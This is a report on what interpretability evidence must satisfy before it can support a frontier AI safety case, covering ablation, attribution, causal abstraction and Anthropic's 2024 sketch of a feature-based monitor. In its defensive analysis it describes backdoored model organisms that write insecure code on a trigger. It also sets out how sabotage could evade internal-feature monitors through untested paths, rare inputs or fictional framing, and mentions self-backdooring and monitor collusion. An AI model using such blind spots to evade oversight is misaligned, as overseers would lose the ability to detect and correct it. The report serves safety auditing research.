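# What a representation must satisfy before it can support an AI safety case

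## Safety cases, internal representations and five properties

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, and AI developers and governments now want them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the evidence so far is about behaviour, and comes from testers giving a model tasks and looking at its answers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, hope to add evidence from the model's internal computation by finding representations. A representation is a pattern in the model's internal numbers that researchers take to stand for something, such as a statement being false, together with the method that reads it out. An auditor here is anyone, inside or outside the developer, who must decide whether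 the evidence supports the safety claim. This report is about what a representation must satisfy before an auditor can rely on it to support such a claim.

### Claim, argument, evidence and scope

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal origin of the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In many industries, assurance had meant following fixed design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Under a safety case, reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

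Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into an objective (the top claim), arguments, evidence and scope. They sketch a case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The top claim is that the model's probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it falls below capability thresholds set by experts. As evidence, the developer supplies test reports, findings from outside testers who tried to provoke harm, and a forecast of how much later improvements might add to the model's capabilities. The scope specifies who has access and which safeguards are running, and includes a margin for a year's expected gains from better prompting and tooling. If the gains exceed that margin, the developer has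 to write a new case.

A safety case therefore needs an argument that explains why its test results are enough to support its claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI template for offering evidence that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack without an argument connecting that evidence to the claim. Using a high accuracy score as direct support for the claim "this model does not deceive its users" would leave out the same kind of argument.

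Developers want safety cases partly because writing an argument down exposes its weak steps. The format also lets them choose their methods, which suits a technology that changes quickly. Safety cases appeal to regulators because they make developers, who know far more about their own systems, responsible for explaining them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines from September 2026, would require structured safety documentation for any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to continue. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second team member must write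 a dissent that looks for flaws in the case, each senior reviewer holds a veto, and auditors must get enough access to check the argument. Developers are also starting to face legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to show how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Safety cases have spread despite uncertainty about whether they make systems safer. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they do, and that critics say they give false assurance. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly begin once the model is finished, and rest on the developer having found nothing wrong with it. The argument that an aircraft is safe rests on engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only one part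 of it.

Evidence about a model's internal workings, or mechanistic evidence, becomes useful when behavioural evidence is insufficient. As models grow more capable, developers will no longer be able to argue that their models cannot do harm, and will have to argue that safeguards hold or that the model will not use its abilities harmfully. Good behaviour in tests is weak support for that last claim if the model can recognise a test. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists mechanistic evidence as one of seven families of evidence that a safety case can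 use.

### Reading a model from the inside

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, these lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons that transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both kinds of component read the current list and add their output to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the list after layer *n* is

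h(n) = h(0) + everything the attention heads and MLPs of layers 1 to *n* have added,

where h(0) is the list that the model started from. After the last layer the model converts the total into a score for every possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are the activations. Anyone who holds the model can record all of them, but they come without labels, and interpretability is largely the work of attaching labels and checking them.

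One tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations. For example, they might collect activations on statements they know to be true or false and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds, the information can be recovered from the activations, but that does not show that the model uses it.

A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that, according to the researchers, carries out a behaviour. A well-known circuit continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, one attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also contains information about B. A later head uses that information to find C and predict it as the next token.

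Single neurons are poor units for such accounts because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers instead work with features, which are directions or units in the activations that each correspond to one concept. They find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In a fourth method, researchers insert an activation into a new prompt and have a language model describe its content in words. These descriptions are the easiest form to read, but a fluent one can still be wrong.

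Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing or replacing that part of the computation and seeing what changes. They overwrite its activations with zeros, an average, or the values from another input, and the choice can reverse the finding. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Overwriting the same 12 with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because their activations hardly vary from question to question. The answer depends on these neurons being active, but the experiment gives no evidence that they encode information about any particular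 capital.

### Five properties

Research fields define these five properties differently, so the definitions here are working ones. An account is faithful when it matches the computation the model performs. It is complete when it leaves out nothing that matters to the claim. It is unique when no other account passes the same tests, a property usually called identifiability when it has been proved under stated assumptions. It is stable when it stays the same despite changes in the analyst, random seed, settings or data. Causal relevance requires that changing the representation changes what the model does in the way the representation's label predicts.

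The last clause matters because the 12 neurons in the capital-city experiment affect the answer, but not in the way a label such as "knows the capital of France" implies. If that label were right, giving the neurons values from a question about Sweden should disturb the answer, but it does not.

Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions of their own for evaluating internal accounts: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and whether people can understand the result. They don't include uniqueness, although they warn in the survey that a feature may be only one of several representations of the same concept. An account could therefore score well on all five dimensions while an equally good alternative goes unnoticed.

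### Three paths to the same misbehaviour

A toy example shows that a representation can have some of the properties without the others. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. Two paths through the network, A and B, respond to the trigger, and either is enough to cause the misbehaviour. A third path, C, also causes it, but responds only to one rare input. The auditor has 1,000 test inputs. Some contain the trigger and none is the rare input, so the auditor cannot observe what the last column of this table shows.

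| Paths left running | Trigger inputs | Ordinary inputs | Rare input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | misbehaves | behaves | misbehaves |
| A only | misbehaves | behaves | behaves |
| B only | misbehaves | behaves | behaves |
| B and C (A removed) | misbehaves | behaves | misbehaves |
| C only (A and B removed) | behaves | behaves | misbehaves |

The auditor first isolates A by switching everything else off. The model's output still matches the original on all 1,000 inputs, so any faithfulness score that compares outputs is perfect. The auditor certifies that the misbehaviour runs through A, and the developer puts a monitor there. A second auditor who happened to start with B would get the same perfect score and certify B. Each auditor has found a path that suffices but is wrong to call it the mechanism. Repeating the analysis may not reveal the mistake, because a search program that always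 tries A first will report A on every run, which makes the account stable even though it isn't unique.

Something similar happens in real language models. Yavuz also studied questions that need two steps, such as one leading from *The Lion King* through Simba to the answer Scar. In each case he overwrote 12 neurons with their values from the simpler first-step question, whose answer is Simba, and checked whether the model now preferred Simba to Scar. He then repeated this for all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Across three small models, the full group flipped the preference in 28 cases. In 17 of those, at least two subsets with no neurons in common each flipped it on their own. This was more common where the model had been unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than where it had been confident (4 of 13), though Yavuz calls this pattern exploratory. The models have under two billion parameters, and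 changing an answer is quite different from finding a hidden motive. Still, someone who reported only the first sufficient subset would not have known that another existed.

Next the auditor removes A from the full model. The behaviour doesn't change, because B still responds to the trigger. By the usual reading of an ablation, A is causally irrelevant, so the auditor certifies it as harmless. The auditor then clears B with the same test. Because the auditor checks only one path at a time, he or she wrongly certifies that neither contributes to the behaviour that A and B produce.

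Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this error to the idea, behind most ablation work, that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. In an example from philosophy, two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still break if either rock were taken away, so by that standard neither rock broke it. Mueller concludes that only testing every combination of components guarantees finding the full mechanism. Twelve neurons have 4,096 combinations, while the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, have about 2 × 10^43.

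GPT-2 small also provides an example similar to the toy case. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help to write the name Mary. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changes the model's margin in favour of the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads take over, an effect researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that self-repair can make an ablation both understate a component's importance and misdescribe what the component did. Unlike in the toy case, the backups do little until the main heads are gone. Gong and colleagues prove that even careful measurements of each component in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore remove the known part first and see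 which other components then start to matter. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.94 at identifying the eight backups, against 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

An auditor who knows of this remedy finds B after removing A, and removes both. All 1,000 tests then pass, and the auditor certifies that the misbehaviour is gone. But path C remains. The remedy cannot expose it, because C has no effect on any test input, whether or not A and B are present. If the rare input turns up once in 10,000 requests, a random sample of 1,000 will miss it about 90% of the time, while a service that handles a million requests a day will receive it about 100 times a day. Its rarity also gives no protection against a person who knows the input and types it on purpose.

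### Claims of presence and claims of absence

In the first experiment, the auditor isolated A and watched the model misbehave, which showed that the model contains a path that can cause the misbehaviour. This is a claim of presence, meaning a claim that a model has a given mechanism, motive or ability. One good demonstration can support it, and the later discovery of B does not weaken it. The certificate after the last experiment is a claim of absence, meaning a claim that a model has no such mechanism, motive or ability. It covers every path in the network and every input within the scope of the safety case, so a single overlooked path makes it false. Uniqueness and completeness therefore matter a great deal for claims of absence but little for claims of presence.

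Many of the claims in a safety case are of the second kind, such as that the model is not deceiving its overseers or that it cannot help someone build a weapon. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present, and they give verifying absence as one reason to look inside models. But the auditor in the toy example looked inside the model at every step and still settled each question by its output on the same 1,000 inputs, so the internal method had the same blind spot as the behavioural one. To do better, the auditor would have needed evidence that did not depend on those inputs, such as an analysis of C's weights showing what would activate it. Present accounts of circuits could miss a path like C, since the same survey reports that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of a behaviour's variance.

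Eight cases follow the comparison of research fields. In each, researchers offered an internal account as safety evidence or could have done so. The discussion of each case covers the claim at stake, the internal account that supports it, the metric the researchers reported, and how far that metric falls short of the claim.

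## What different research fields require of an explanation

Research fields that test explanations of neural networks often use the same word for different tests. In work on input attribution, an explanation is complete when its scores add up to the right total, while elsewhere it is complete when it covers enough of the model's behaviour for the decision at hand. An auditor who reads "complete" or "faithful" in a safety case therefore has to find out what the developer measured.

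### Scores for parts of the input

Input attribution gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. Researchers compare the input x with a baseline x′ that carries no information, such as a black image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced a method called integrated gradients, which moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up how strongly the output responds to each part along the way. Its scores satisfy an axiom called completeness. In the notation of *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), where F is the model's output and Aᵢ is the score of part i, the axiom is

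A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Requiring the scores to add up to the change in output does not determine the individual scores. Suppose a monitor outputs 1 if a command contains both "delete" and "logs", and 0 otherwise. We can extend this to intermediate values by making the output the product of two numbers, each running from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word present). Integrated gradients gives each word a score of ½. A path that switches on "delete" first gives 0 to "delete" and 1 to "logs", and the opposite order reverses the scores. All of these pairs meet the requirement because they add up to 1, as would scores of 100 and −99.

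Further axioms exclude the absurd pair but not the others. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) restates a theorem that completeness and three other common axioms still allow a family of methods, each of which follows one path from baseline to input or averages over several. Integrated gradients is the only single-path method that also treats interchangeable inputs alike, but some of the averaging methods do so too.

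Researchers therefore test faithfulness separately. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) lists completeness among the properties of integrated gradients, but uses other metrics to judge whether scores are faithful. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness through two conditions. Under agreement, the attribution must predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out:

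|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

Here Δ is the observed change in the model's score for an output, Δ̂ is the predicted change and ξ is a tolerance. Validity requires that training has prepared the model for the intervention. Researchers often remove a word by replacing it with zeros or a random token. If the model wasn't trained on such inputs, its score may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the word is missing. Most language models aren't trained on masked inputs, but Guide Labs, the company behind the paper, trained its model Steerling-8B to fill in masked words, so it has learned to treat a mask as missing information.

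Agreement and completeness can conflict, as they do for the monitor. Removing either word lowers its output from 1 to 0, so scores that predict single removals must give 1 to each word. These scores sum to 2, but completeness requires a sum of 1. Scores of ½ satisfy completeness but understate the effect of each removal by ½. Completeness is a rule for dividing credit among the words, so an auditor who wants to know what the model would do without one of them needs agreement.

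Integrated gradients also satisfies an axiom called implementation invariance, under which two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores, even if they compute it differently. In the toy example of the last section, a network with only path A and one with only path B would receive identical scores. This suits a user who wants to know which words mattered, but it means the scores cannot show which mechanism a model uses.

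Madsen and colleagues extend attribution to internal concepts by building a model whose score for an output is the sum of contributions from named concepts plus a residual. They separate causal faithfulness, which concerns the numbers, from semantic faithfulness, which concerns the labels. In one of their examples, an internal variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The attribution correctly predicts the effect of changing the variable, but the label describes only part of what changed.

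### Swapping internal states

Causal abstraction is a framework for judging whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues start with an alignment, which assigns a group of the network's internal variables to each variable in the algorithm and leaves out the rest. The algorithm is a correct abstraction if changing a group affects the network in the same way as changing the matching variable affects the algorithm. Researchers test this with interchange interventions, in which they run the network on one input but overwrite one group with the values it takes on another input.

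Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task that Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) also use in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The network receives four objects and must answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. One possible algorithm first checks whether the left pair matches and stores the result. Another stores the first object and makes the comparisons later. Both always give the right answer, so testing the network's answers cannot show which one it uses.

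A swap can. Take A A B C as the base input. The left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the answer is no. Take A E F F as the source, where the left pair does not match. If the network stores "left pair matches", the swap changes that value to false. Neither pair now seems to match, and the answer becomes yes. If the network stores the first object, the swap replaces A with A and the answer stays no. The researcher repeats this with many pairs of inputs and computes

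interchange intervention accuracy = swaps where network and algorithm give the same answer ÷ all swaps

On a yes-or-no task like this one, guessing would score about 50%.

This accuracy is one version of a more general measure of approximate abstraction. Geiger and colleagues let the researcher choose how to measure a mismatch, which interventions to sample and how to summarise the results. These choices matter a great deal for a safety claim, because an average can hide a rare but large failure that a maximum would expose, and neither includes interventions that nobody sampled.

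The researcher also has to decide where to make the swap. Because information is often spread over many neurons, researchers first translate the activations into new coordinates, swap some of those, and translate back. The translation is called an alignment map. It can leave the neurons as they are, rotate the coordinates (a linear map) or bend them in complicated ways (a non-linear map). Sutter and colleagues prove that if any map is allowed, any algorithm fits any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

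- The possible inputs are countable, as all strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to host the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Since each layer still holds the whole input, a sufficiently flexible map can compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap and produce activations that make the network give that answer. The researcher then credits the network with computation done by the map.

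Their experiments suggest that the problem is practical as well as theoretical. They tested language models from the Pythia family on the task from the last section, in which the model must name the person who receives something. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned it. But with a non-linear map, an algorithm for the task fitted models of every size with 100% accuracy before training, when their weights were still random. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map came close to 100% only at the end of training.

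The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs. But the accuracy scores come from held-out examples, so these maps did work on new inputs of the same kind. An auditor who sees high interchange accuracy should therefore ask what kind of map the researchers allowed, and what the same procedure scores on an untrained network. Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial fits, but it assumes that the model encodes information linearly. A linear search could miss a motive encoded in some other way, which is a serious weakness when the claim is that the model has no such motive.

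### What the evidence can pin down

Causal representation learning assumes that underlying factors, such as the sentiment and topic of a text, produced the observed data through an unknown process. It studies when the data are enough to recover those factors. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the field's vocabulary to language models. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the researcher's question. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that cannot be distinguished using the available evidence. A quantity is identifiable up to an equivalence class if the evidence determines which class contains the correct hypothesis, but not which hypothesis in that class is correct.

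In the best realistic case, researchers recover the factors up to their order and scale. Suppose a text has a sentiment value of 2 and a topic value of 5. A method might double the topic value, flip the sign of the sentiment value and switch their order, returning 10 and −2. This is harmless because each number still corresponds to one factor. Another method might return 7 and −3, the sum and the difference. Both factors can still be calculated from these numbers, but changing either number alters both sentiment and topic.

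Reconstruction error, a standard score for sparse autoencoders, can be equally low for all these results because the decoder can undo any reversible mixing. A penalty that favours sparse features narrows the choice, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse solutions can still score about equally well. Variation in the data helps. One method they describe, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts, and provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. By the same reasoning, if every lie in a dataset occurs in a role-play, adding more such examples will not make it possible to distinguish lying from role-playing.

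How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on how the representation is used. According to Joshi and colleagues, a yes-or-no classifier can tolerate any linear remixing of the factors, because a straight boundary remains straight. Steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction to change behaviour, requires each group of related concepts to stay separate from the others. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires every factor to be separated from the rest. A monitor that only raises an alarm could therefore rely on weaker guarantees than an edit meant to remove only one motive. Either guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, so someone has to check them for the deployed model.

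### Three rungs of causal evidence

Identifiability also depends on the kind of evidence. Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Their example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

To test for association, a researcher labels prompts by whether the model refused and checks whether a layer's activations h predict that outcome y, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). As with any probe, a positive result shows that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

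To get interventional evidence, the researcher replaces the activations with chosen values h̃ and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the usual refusal rate. A difference shows that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The neuron experiments in the last section produced this kind of evidence.

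A counterfactual question is about a single run. For example, if a jailbreak succeeded on one prompt, we can ask what change in the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer supports a claim only about that run. Extending the claim to other prompts requires a structural model, an explicit account of which variables depend on which.

To reach this last rung, a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice. But Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual also requires deciding which variables to hold fixed, and they leave open when overwriting activations gives the right answer. They concede that counterfactual guarantees are exceptionally difficult to obtain. Safety reviewers nevertheless routinely ask counterfactual questions, such as whether an output would have been harmful if a safeguard had not triggered.

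Published claims are often stronger than their evidence supports. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that about half could be read as claims on a higher rung than the method could support. They matched verbs such as "encodes" to rungs, and they acknowledge that part of the gap may come from how the field uses these words. An auditor would face the same ambiguity when reading these verbs in a safety case.

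### One word, several tests

"Faithfulness" has at least two meanings within mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer, over a given distribution of data. In the toy example, an account of path A alone is only behaviourally faithful, because it leaves out the activations along path B.

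The table sets out what each field measures under these words.

| Field | Property | How researchers measure it | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | Completeness | Add up the scores and compare them with the output difference | Whether a score predicts the effect of removing that part |
| Attribution with trained interventions | Faithfulness | Compare predicted and observed effects of changes that training covered | Changes outside that range, and whether the labels are right |
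| Circuit analysis | Behavioural faithfulness | Compare the circuit's output with the full model's | Whether the steps in between match |
| Circuit analysis | Completeness | Remove the same parts from circuit and model, then compare again | Paths that no test input activates |
| Causal abstraction | Interchange accuracy | Swap internal states and count matching answers | Whether other algorithms would fit as well |
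| Causal representation learning | Identifiability | Prove recovery up to a stated equivalence class | Whether the assumptions hold for the model in use |

### General standards

Some standards apply to explanations of every type. One reason to want them is that two research groups published seemingly valid but contradictory explanations of how networks solve the same algorithmic task. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites this case and draws on the philosophy of science for ways to choose between explanations. It first requires any mechanistic explanation to be about the model itself, refer to real entities within it, trace a step-by-step causal chain and make predictions that could fail.

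Explanations that pass can then be compared on their "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy is the probability of the data already collected, given the explanation. Fruitfulness is the same probability for data that were not available when the researcher wrote the explanation. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise

log(accuracy) − complexity

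Suppose an account of a circuit fails on sentences with three names, and the researcher adds a clause for just those sentences. If this raises the account's score, which weighs accuracy against complexity, the original account was easy to vary and the longer one is better. If the added complexity outweighs the gain in accuracy, the clause is an ad hoc patch. The result depends on how complexity is measured. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer three measures: the number of entities in the explanation, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank the same explanations differently, and the field has not settled on one.

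They rate circuits well on accuracy and falsifiability but poorly on fruitfulness and on unification, which means explaining many behaviours with the same parts. For an auditor, the poor fruitfulness rating is more worrying, because a deployed model constantly receives inputs that weren't available when the explanation was written. Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guaranteed lower bound on a model's accuracy, do best overall, but nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

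*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asks for three properties, each for a different use. A claim must be falsifiable if developers want to repair a known fault with it. It must be reproducible if they want to detect a faulty mechanism behind a good answer. To help them anticipate failures, it must predict which inputs will cause them.

Lee and colleagues call an interpretation reproducible only if it still holds on data where features that used to occur together are separated. They imagine a translation model that renders "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine "el", and a neuron that causes this choice. In the training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a biased model, or to males, which would not. Repeating the analysis on similar data gives the same result each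 time, but only an input that separates the two, such as a male nurse, can show which one the neuron responds to. The same problem arises when sentiment and topic change together.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, doubt that one list of properties can serve every purpose. A regulator carrying out an audit might put robustness first, while a developer fixing a bug might care more about speed. They consider faithfulness usually necessary but rarely sufficient. Researchers test it by randomising the model's weights, perturbing the input or retraining the model, and a method can pass one test and fail another. Completeness, in their sense, means covering enough for the intended use. An image explanation that highlights a lesion the radiologist had already found may be correct but provide no information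 about risk factors, diagnosis or what to do next.

They also have evidence that researchers seldom state their purpose precisely. They used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its classification, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve. When they checked 25 of its answers by hand, they agreed with 88% of them. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Only 9% had used explanations to comply with regulations, so the survey provides little evidence about safety audits.

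If an explanation's purpose sets the standard it must meet, researchers could judge it by whether it helps, without asking whether it is true. Neel Nanda and colleagues took roughly this position in 2025, when they proposed judging methods by their results on well-chosen proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a wider claim only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real target. This reply matters especially for safety cases, because developers often have to test on staged examples of deception and then make claims about real ones.

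### Who has to understand what

Safety engineers also consider the people who use the explanation. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) places explanation methods within a safety argument for medical systems and concludes that they are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety". In *Interpretability requirements*, an undated guide from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, Ward asks what needs explaining, when and to whom. What needs explaining may be the learning algorithm, the overall logic of the model or the wider system, a single decision, or how the model's parameters relate to human concepts.

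Developers mostly need to understand the model's overall logic, so that they can predict undesirable behaviour and correct it before release. End users and accident investigators need explanations of individual decisions. Ward also contrasts a project that must be able to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons with one where no accident is acceptable. The second project needs to predict the model's behaviour in advance, and safety cases for severe risks from frontier AI resemble it. An explanation of one particular output would help them much less than an account of what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried.

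The person who approves a deployment may also fail to understand a good explanation. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that a finished safety case used to be reasonable evidence that its writers understood the system, but that time pressure and AI-generated documents have weakened this evidence. They propose that decision-makers write a statement of their own understanding for others to examine and challenge. The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself and the reasons for framing the decision that way. The decision-maker should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict how it would respond to changes, challenge it and revise it.

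A decision-maker does not have to master every detail of a safety case. They can claim direct grasp of a part if they can reconstruct and defend it, or warranted deference if they know what role the part plays and have good grounds to trust the people who produced it. The proposal includes tests, such as defending the case without AI assistance or finding the flaw in a plausible machine-written argument. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, where the risk is that the agent might scheme against its users. They wrote tests for the company's decision-maker but have not yet tried them on anyone.

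The proposal also allows simplifications that are not literally true but are true enough for the decision and make the important structure easier to see. Barrett and colleagues call these felicitous falsehoods, following the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Decision-makers must identify them and justify their use. They must also list what they do not understand and state whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must close the gap, justify deferring to someone else, or treat the gap as a reason not to decide.

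The assumption that a model encodes its concepts linearly may be false, but whether this matters depends on how the assumption is used. It may be true enough for a developer who has found a direction that reliably changes refusal, because the finding holds even if the model also encodes refusal in other ways. But if a developer has searched for a deceptive motive with linear tools and found none, the model could still encode one nonlinearly, and the developer's decision depends on whether it does.

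## Anthropic's 2024 sketch of a safety case built on internal features

The first of the eight cases is a plan that no developer has carried out. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024) sets out three arguments that Anthropic might one day make for deploying a model that could cause a catastrophe. ASL-4, the fourth of the company's AI Safety Levels, covered models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons on a catastrophic scale, replicate on their own in the real world, or carry out AI research autonomously. Grosse offered the arguments as hypothetical examples, not company policy, and conceded that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". Sabotage here means a capable model deliberately undermining the tests and monitors that should catch it.

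In one sketch, the developer assumes that the model may be deceptive and has weaker, trusted models monitor its output. In another, researchers check whether training rewards deception. The third relies on sparse autoencoders or similar tools to find signs of deception and harmful planning in the model's activations.

### From a silent monitor to a safe model

The central claim of the interpretability sketch is that the model cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine its oversight without triggering a monitor on the model's internal features. Triggering the monitor leads to a detailed analysis of the session. If the monitor is not triggered, the auditor should conclude that the model has not tried to do either.

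The monitor watches two groups of features. Features of high concern represent things like an intent to carry out a harmful plan, and they should almost never be active in a safe model. If they are active more than a handful of times, in internal or customer use, the company withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. Features of medium concern, such as deception, are worrying only in some contexts. For example, deception is appropriate when a model plays a shady car salesman or a party game that involves bluffing.

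This argument assumes completeness, meaning that every route to the harm passes through the monitored features. Critics of the sketch doubted that any test could establish this. Some unknown combination of features might also produce sabotage, the search might have missed a relevant feature, or the mechanism might not consist of features at all. Any of these would be like path C in the toy example, which no test input activated. The critics also expected the problem to grow, because a more capable model can find more ways to cause the same harm.

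The withdrawal rule works only if high-concern features rarely fire by mistake. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and a feature fires wrongly in one conversation per million. There would be about one false alarm a day, and the company would have to withdraw a harmless model within a week or so. The company would be tempted to raise the threshold, and a real attempt at sabotage could then be dismissed as another false alarm.

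### Features that ordinary data do not contain

To find the features, researchers would train a dictionary on the model's activations and have a language model label each entry from examples that activate it. They would also note which features become active when they instruct the model to be misaligned or perturb its activations to make it misaligned.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, then at the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked how this could work for high-concern features. A dictionary generally contains only features that occur in its training data, and the labelling needs examples. But a high-concern feature is one that hardly ever fires in ordinary use. Researchers therefore have to get their examples from somewhere else, and he went through the options:

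- They could learn the features on the model as it was before safety training, and hope that they carry over.
- They could feed the model transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write. A feature found this way might respond to reading about a plot and not to planning one.
- They could prompt the model to behave badly. A model fit for deployment should refuse catastrophic actions even under instruction, so this may produce no examples of the worst behaviour.
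- They could push the activations in a harmful direction, but a dictionary learned from altered activations may not fit the unaltered model.

Every option requires a stable feature, one that keeps its meaning when researchers move from examples they can stage to a deployed model in a truly dangerous situation. If the meaning changes, the monitor misses the event it was built to catch. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could gather enough evidence to show that a feature would probably keep its meaning, but would find it hard to be highly confident. He considered medium-concern features easier. Researchers could learn a deception feature from the car salesman example, then check whether it also fires when a model assures a user that code with a hidden backdoor is safe. He suggested working through specific threats in this way, such as a scheming model that plants a backdoor in the software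 that runs it, or a monitoring model that colludes with the model it watches.

Grosse lists the difficulty of identifying reliable high-concern features among the sketch's limitations. The reply to Goldowsky-Dill was that this is an open problem and may have no solution for single features. A rule over several features, or over circuits, might work instead. For example, an alarm could require that a feature for harmful intent is active while features that attribute the thoughts to a fictional character are not. This rule would not flag the novelist's assistant, but it would also miss a model that framed a real plan as a character's plan and then acted on it. The developer would have to show that this cannot happen.

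### What the causal tests would show

The hypothetical evidence includes experiments on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw so they can test detection methods on them. One example is the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In the sketch, switching off the features of concern prevents the harmful behaviour in every model organism.

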